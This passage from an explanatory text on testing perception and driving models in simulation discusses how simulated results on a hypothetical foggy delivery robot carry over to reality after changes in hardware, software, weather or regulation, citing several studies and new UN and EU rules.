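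One alternative to real-world tests is to repeat the simulated tests in a second simulator and trust only the results on which both simulators agree. Some researchers call such simulators digital siblings.

How much this helps depends on whether the simulators make the same mistakes. The robot's simulator missed 90 of 170 real failures and raised 20 false alarms among 830 real passes. Suppose a second simulator has the same error rates but makes its errors independently. About 48 of the real failures and 790 of the real passes would then pass in both simulators, so the false omission rate among tests that pass in both would fall from 10% to about 6%. But if both simulators render the fog too thin and miss the same 90 failures, the rate will stay at about 10%, and the agreement between them would make the developers more confident without improving safety.

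Different simulators are likely to share flaws, because they may use the same fog formula or pedestrian library, or simulate cameras without noise. Agreement between simulators can't reveal these flaws, because two accurate simulators would also agree.

In the study of vision-language-action models, all three simulated benchmarks ranked the newer GR00T model above the original π0 under changes of layout, but π0 did better on the real robot. The real difference, calculated back from the published MMRV, was only about 2 percentage points, well within the noise, so this is weak evidence that the benchmarks share a flaw. Under changes of vision, two of the three benchmarks ranked π0.5 first, so a majority vote would have picked it, but the newer GR00T model came first on the real robot.

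Disagreement between simulators is more informative than agreement. If a model passes a setting in one simulator and fails it in another, at least one simulator gives the wrong result, and the developers know this before real-world testing. Those settings are good candidates for real-world replay. The developers should also replay a random sample of the settings on which the simulators agree, because a flaw shared by the simulators may not cause them to disagree.

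## What changes between the test and the deployed system

The robot's false omission rate of 10% was measured for one detector with one camera, on single photographs in one mix of weather. In use, the robot moves, its developers update its software, and the seasons change. Each change invalidates only some of the earlier results, so the developers need to know which tests to repeat.

### From single photographs to a moving robot

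Offline testing runs a model on stored images and compares each output with the correct one. In online testing, the model controls a real or simulated vehicle, so its outputs affect what the camera records next. For example, a steering command turns the camera along with the car (*Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, 2019).

In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three steering networks offline and online: Autumn and Chauffeur, mentioned earlier, and Komanda. They generated 90 scenarios in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, so that every combination of values for any two of 32 attributes, such as road type and weather, occurred at least once. A network passed offline if its steering error averaged less than 2.5°, and online if the car stayed within about 1 metre of the lane's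 centre. The researchers chose these limits to match, since a car heading 2.5° off course at 30 km/h drifts about 1 metre in 2.7 seconds.

| Network | Passed both | Passed offline, failed online | Failed offline, passed online | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

For the three networks, the offline and online tests gave different results in 46%, 63% and 60% of the scenarios. Of the 194 offline passes across all three, 150 (77%) failed online. The failure rate for all online runs was 83%, so passing offline said little about whether a network would pass online. In one scenario, the steering error stayed below 1° in every image, but small errors accumulated as the car drove, and it ended up more than 1.5 metres from the centre of the lane. Tests on stored images can't detect this, because the images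 show the view from a car that stays on course whatever the network outputs.

The reverse case, a large error that does no harm, was rare, as only two of the 76 offline failures passed online. Both were just over the offline limit, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the car would have drifted further on a longer road. But they averaged the error over a whole drive, and a large error in a single image can be harmless. Suppose the delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, processes ten images a second and needs 3 metres to stop. If it misses the woman in one image, it travels only 15 cm before the next.

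Even if the detector misses her in every image at 12 metres, that may not matter, because there is less fog between them as the robot approaches. By the earlier formula, her contrast at fog density 60 is about 7% at 12 metres and 20% at 6 metres. If the detector finds her at 6 metres, the robot can still stop in time, even though the detector failed on the photograph at 12 metres. The test can also miss a real problem if the braking software waits for three detections in a row to avoid braking for spurious boxes. A score hovering around 0.5 may then pass on one photograph but still delay the braking.

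The single-image results therefore show whether the detector finds a person at a given distance, but not whether the robot stops. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions in which the offline test alone would be enough. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, they had found no rule that could predict with more than 71% accuracy whether the two tests would agree.

Their online tests were simulated too. To justify this, they compared each network's errors on simulated and real drives with similar steering, and found average differences of 0.6° to 2.0°. They concluded that simulated images can replace real ones. That conclusion seems too generous, because they counted any difference up to 2.5° as consistent, which is as large as the error allowed for an offline pass. For Chauffeur, a third of the 92 pairs differed by more than that, and every drive in the comparison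 was in sunshine.

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* compared four ways of testing a small physical car that drove around obstacles on indoor tracks. In full simulation, everything was virtual. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the physical car moved, but its driving software received simulated sensor data. In mixed reality, the software received real sensor data with simulated objects inserted. In the last setup, everything was real. The researchers tested a DAVE-2 network trained on real camera images and a modular system that located obstacles with a depth sensor. The table shows how many runs failed.

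| System and track | Real | Full simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder obstacle layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Depth-sensor system, harder obstacle layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

With an easier layout, neither system failed in any setup, and the depth-sensor system never failed in the unfamiliar room. For the same camera network, the errors in full simulation were all false alarms in one room and all missed failures in the other, so no single correction to the simulated failure rate would fit both rooms.

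Given identical commands, the simulated car turned left in a circle 45% smaller than the physical car's. Using the physical car with simulated images removed this error, but the camera network still failed all five runs on the harder layout, so the simulated images were enough to make it fail. The modular system's failures also came from perception. When the researchers gave its planner the obstacles' true positions, it had no failures in simulation or reality.

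There were few runs. Five failures in five runs against none in five is unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.008), but four in eight against none in eight could be (p ≈ 0.08). The researchers also acknowledge that their simulator's simple rendering may have widened the gap.

Mixed reality would suit the delivery robot. It could drive along a real foggy pavement while software inserts a rendered pedestrian into its camera images, and nobody would be hurt if it failed to brake. The software would have to show the pedestrian in the right place and with the right amount of fog. In the study, the inserted obstacles did not always line up with real ones. For two obstacles side by side, the IoU between their real and inserted positions fell from 0.75 at 40 cm to 0.29 at 160 cm.

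### Compressing or retraining the model

For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving systems, each at a different company. They conclude that evidence from simulation and development doesn't always transfer to deployed vehicles. One engineer described models that behave differently after they are converted, optimised and installed on the vehicle's more limited computer. The interviews are good evidence that the problem occurs in industry, but not of how common or severe it is, because they provide no measurements and the team recruited seven of the nine participants through its existing contacts.

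Quantization, a common optimisation, stores the network's numbers with less precision, which shifts its scores slightly. A drop of 0.04 would not change the decision at a score of 0.91, but it would turn the robot's 0.53 at fog density 50 into 0.49, and the robot would drive on. The results most at risk are the passes near the threshold. The developers can find the affected results in minutes by running both versions of the detector on the same stored images and listing the decisions that change. They should do this on the robot's own computer, with photographs as well as renderings. If no decision changes on the 50 photographs of settings that passed in simulation, the 95% upper bound on the share of such settings where the decision would change is still about 6%.

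This comparison can't detect a delay. If the new version takes 0.4 seconds longer to process an image, the robot travels another 60 cm before it brakes, even if every box and score is the same. Only a test with the robot moving would show the difference.

Retraining can change any score, so it invalidates the old detector's simulated passes, its certificates and its false omission rate. The developers can still use the 100 photographs if they took them with the current camera and did not train on them. They can run the new detector on all 100 and compare the results with new simulations of the same settings. They should keep the original weights of 18 and 2, because those reflect how they selected the settings. They can't reuse the photographs indefinitely, because choosing the best of many detectors on the same photographs makes the final estimate too optimistic, as repeated attempts to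 find a passing box did.

Regression testing means repeating a fixed set of tests after each change. *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems* (Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues, 2025) describes how ANYbotics, a maker of four-legged inspection robots, adopted a tool that searches for difficult obstacle layouts. All eight of the company's engineers surveyed chose regression testing as a valuable use of the tool.

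An old test set can miss a new version's weaknesses. Khatiri and colleagues built 429 tests by searching for failures of one navigation algorithm, and that algorithm succeeded in 40.3% of them. A second algorithm succeeded in 71.2% of the same tests, and in 68.3% of 422 tests built to challenge it specifically. The overall drop of 2.9 percentage points could be due to chance, but the second algorithm's success rate in L-shaped corridors fell from 48.1% in the first set to 34.8% in the second. This is a reason to search for the robot's failures again after retraining, as well as repeating the old 1,000 settings.

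Half of the engineers reported marginal concern about the sim-to-real gap, and half reported none. One said that every failure they had seen had already appeared in the tool's tests. Yet field tests of the released algorithm found two new types of failure, which the team then asked the tool's developer to reproduce in simulation. One engineer wanted a real-world testing phase too, partly to find problems caused by the robot's limited onboard computing. The researchers surveyed users of their own tool, most of whom had no hands-on experience with it. The tests concerned navigation, where simple shapes may be realistic enough. The engineers' remaining concerns included sensor noise, which matters more for a vision model.

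### A different mix of conditions

The weather can change the robot's failure rate even if the detector stays the same. In the test mix, 10% of settings failed in simulation, and the weighted replays gave a real failure rate of 17%. Suppose the robot's owner moves it to a riverside district, where such settings make up 30% of its use. If 10% of the simulated passes and 80% of the simulated failures still fail outdoors, the expected failure rate is

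$$0.70 \times 10\% + 0.30 \times 80\% = 31\%.$$

The developers need no new photographs for this calculation, because the individual test results are still valid and only the averages over the old mix are out of date. To notice the change, the developers need the robot to record the fog density and sun elevation in which it works, so that they can compare them with the test mix.

The calculation is correct only if the failure rates within the two groups stay the same, but those rates are also averages over different conditions. The simulated passes include clear afternoons and fog just thin enough for the woman to score 0.53. By the river, a larger share of the passes will be close to the threshold, where a small gap can cause a missed failure. If 15% of the passes now failed outdoors, the total would be 34.5%. Splitting the passes into thin and moderate fog would improve the correction,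 but with only 50 replayed passes, each part would have a very wide interval.

Reweighting also requires that the replays included the new conditions. In winter, pedestrians wear hoods and carry umbrellas, wet leaves cover the pavement, and the lens cover collects salt and scratches. None of the robot's tests included these, so their effect on its failure rate is unknown. The developers could add umbrellas to the simulator in an afternoon, but they would still need photographs of real ones to measure the gap between simulated and real results.

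Two of the engineers told Song and colleagues that some companies judge a system ready when it keeps behaving as expected while it accumulates mileage. The robot could meet that standard over an uneventful summer, which would provide no evidence about how it will perform in November. Song and colleagues also report that practitioners keep adding situations from road data to their test collections but have no established method for deciding when a collection is complete. It seems safer to assume that a collection is incomplete, and to treat each new season as a change until the robot has operated through it.

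### A new camera

Suppose the developers replace the robot's camera with a cheaper, noisier one. The weather is the same, and so are the weights of the network. If nobody changes the simulator, all 1,000 simulated results will be the same too, with 900 passes and 100 failures. But outdoors, the detector now receives different images. If 25% of the simulated passes and 85% of the simulated failures now fail outdoors, the real failure rate is

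$$0.90 \times 25\% + 0.10 \times 85\% = 31\%.$$

This is the same total as for the riverside district, but a weather log would not reveal it, and reweighting the old replays cannot correct it. Those replays measured how often a simulated pass failed with the old camera. The new camera changes that rate, and the calculation for a new mix is valid only if the rate stays the same.

The developers need to add the new camera to the simulator, but that isn't enough. Adding it moves some settings from one group to the other, and the model of the new camera has errors of its own. A crude lens model did the most harm in the earlier cone experiments, so the developers should at least recalibrate the lens. A software update that changes automatic exposure or noise reduction can have effects similar to those of a new camera, even if the hardware stays the same.

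All the old photographs, including those taken in clear air, are no longer good evidence about the deployed robot. The developers can replace them with less work by mounting the old and new cameras side by side and photographing the same scenes at the same moment. Because the fog, sun and pedestrian are then the same in both images, a fairly small number of pairs will show whether the scores have shifted and whether the shift is larger in fog. If it is larger, the simulator's estimate of how much fog lowers the score is also wrong.

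### What the robot can check while it drives

A runtime monitor is software that checks for signs of trouble during use, so that the robot can slow down or stop. The simplest kind checks whether current conditions are within the tested range. The robot can calculate the sun's elevation from its clock and position, and measure fog density with a visibility sensor. If the fog density exceeds 40 or the sun is below 15°, conditions are outside the tested range and the robot slows down. This rule is easy to verify, but it only covers the factors that the robot measures. To notice umbrellas, the robot would need a monitor that compares its camera images with those used in the tests.

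Other monitors estimate how uncertain the network is. Stocco and colleagues used such estimates to choose which Donkey Car tests to replay on a physical car. Among the tests that passed in simulation, uncertainty was above the median for 84% of those that failed physically, but also for 34% of those that passed physically. If a monitor on the delivery robot did equally well at a real failure rate of 17%, it would flag about 43% of the images, and two thirds of those flags would be wrong. The failure rate among the unflagged images would be about 5%. That would be a large improvement in safety, but a robot that slowed down for every flagged image might make few deliveries. The researchers measured uncertainty in the simulated laps, so a monitor that works on live images could do better or worse.

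Uncertainty estimates don't help detect errors that a model makes with high confidence. Similarly, comparing the outputs of the five detectors in the stop-sign study didn't reveal the error when all of them missed the sign.

The robot can also repeat a small version of the simulated test on live images by adding a little fog to each one and checking whether the detector still finds the woman. If it doesn't, her score was close to the threshold, and the robot should slow down even though it detected her in the original image. But the check only tests existing detections, so it gives no warning when the detector has already missed her, which is when the robot most needs one.

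Monitors also have a sim-to-real gap. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* points out that researchers have assessed many of the leading monitoring tools only in simulators. A monitor tuned on noise-free renderings may raise false alarms on real photographs because they all contain noise. If the developers raise the alarm threshold enough to stop the false alarms, the monitor may then fail to detect real fog. The study recommends evaluating monitors in mixed reality, with real sensor noise and delays.

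The robot's developers can also tune their monitor on the replay photographs, but they have only five missed failures. Even if the monitor flagged all five, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches would run from 48% to 100%. The developers would need more failures, and separate photographs for tuning and testing.

### Official requirements for virtual testing

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum on vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. They require manufacturers to ensure that virtual testing tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026). WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must also provide evidence from track tests and real-world trials, and keep monitoring and reporting performance after deployment.

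GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists an amendment on simulation that was included in the text put to the vote. The amendment requires manufacturers to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. If the robot's developers did the same, the scope would be an adult standing 12 metres away on a dry pavement, in fog densities up to 69. The limitations would include the 10% of simulated passes that failed outdoors (interval 3% to 22%).

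Assessors can also run virtual tests when they check a manufacturer's claims. GlobalAutoRegs reports that, under proposed guidance, these tests should stay within the toolchain's scope and capability. Experts presented a revised version of the guidance in September 2026. A separate proposal would introduce virtual testing into vehicle regulation more widely. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* (2026), the points listed at a workshop in May as still needing agreement included credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins.

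Reports differ on when the new rules take effect. WAM reported that they would do so about one month after the vote, but The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that a UN official told AFP he expected January 2027. The rules, UN Regulation No. 185, cover passenger and goods vehicles and some light four-wheeled ones (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The invented robot would probably fall outside them. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes delivery robots as a use that may need a vehicle category in future.

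The EU's rules for fully automated vehicles, in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, also require a manufacturer that relies on a virtual toolchain to demonstrate the toolchain's credibility, which they divide into capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, asks applicants to verify that converting and optimising a trained model has not harmed its required properties. For the robot, that would mean comparing the detector before and after quantization.

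A system that meets such requirements may still not be safe enough. The engineers in Song and colleagues' study described certification tests as a minimum and reported no generally effective way to set the final acceptance criterion.

### When to replay again

The robot's developers should plan new real-world tests when any of the following happens:

- They change the camera, the lens, its cover or the software that processes the images. They then need new photographs in clear air as well as in fog.
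- They retrain the detector and have already used the stored photographs for training or to choose between versions.
- Compressing or converting the detector changes a braking decision on any stored photograph.
- They change the robot's speed, brakes or braking rule, or the detector becomes slower. This calls for tests with the robot moving.
- The robot enters a season or district with weather, clothing or objects that no replay included.
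- Its logs show that conditions near the edge of the tested range have become more common.
- A monitor starts to give many more or many fewer alarms in similar weather.
- The robot misses a pedestrian in conditions that passed in simulation. The developers should repeat that setting and its neighbours, and also draw a new random sample of passes to find out whether the false omission rate has risen.
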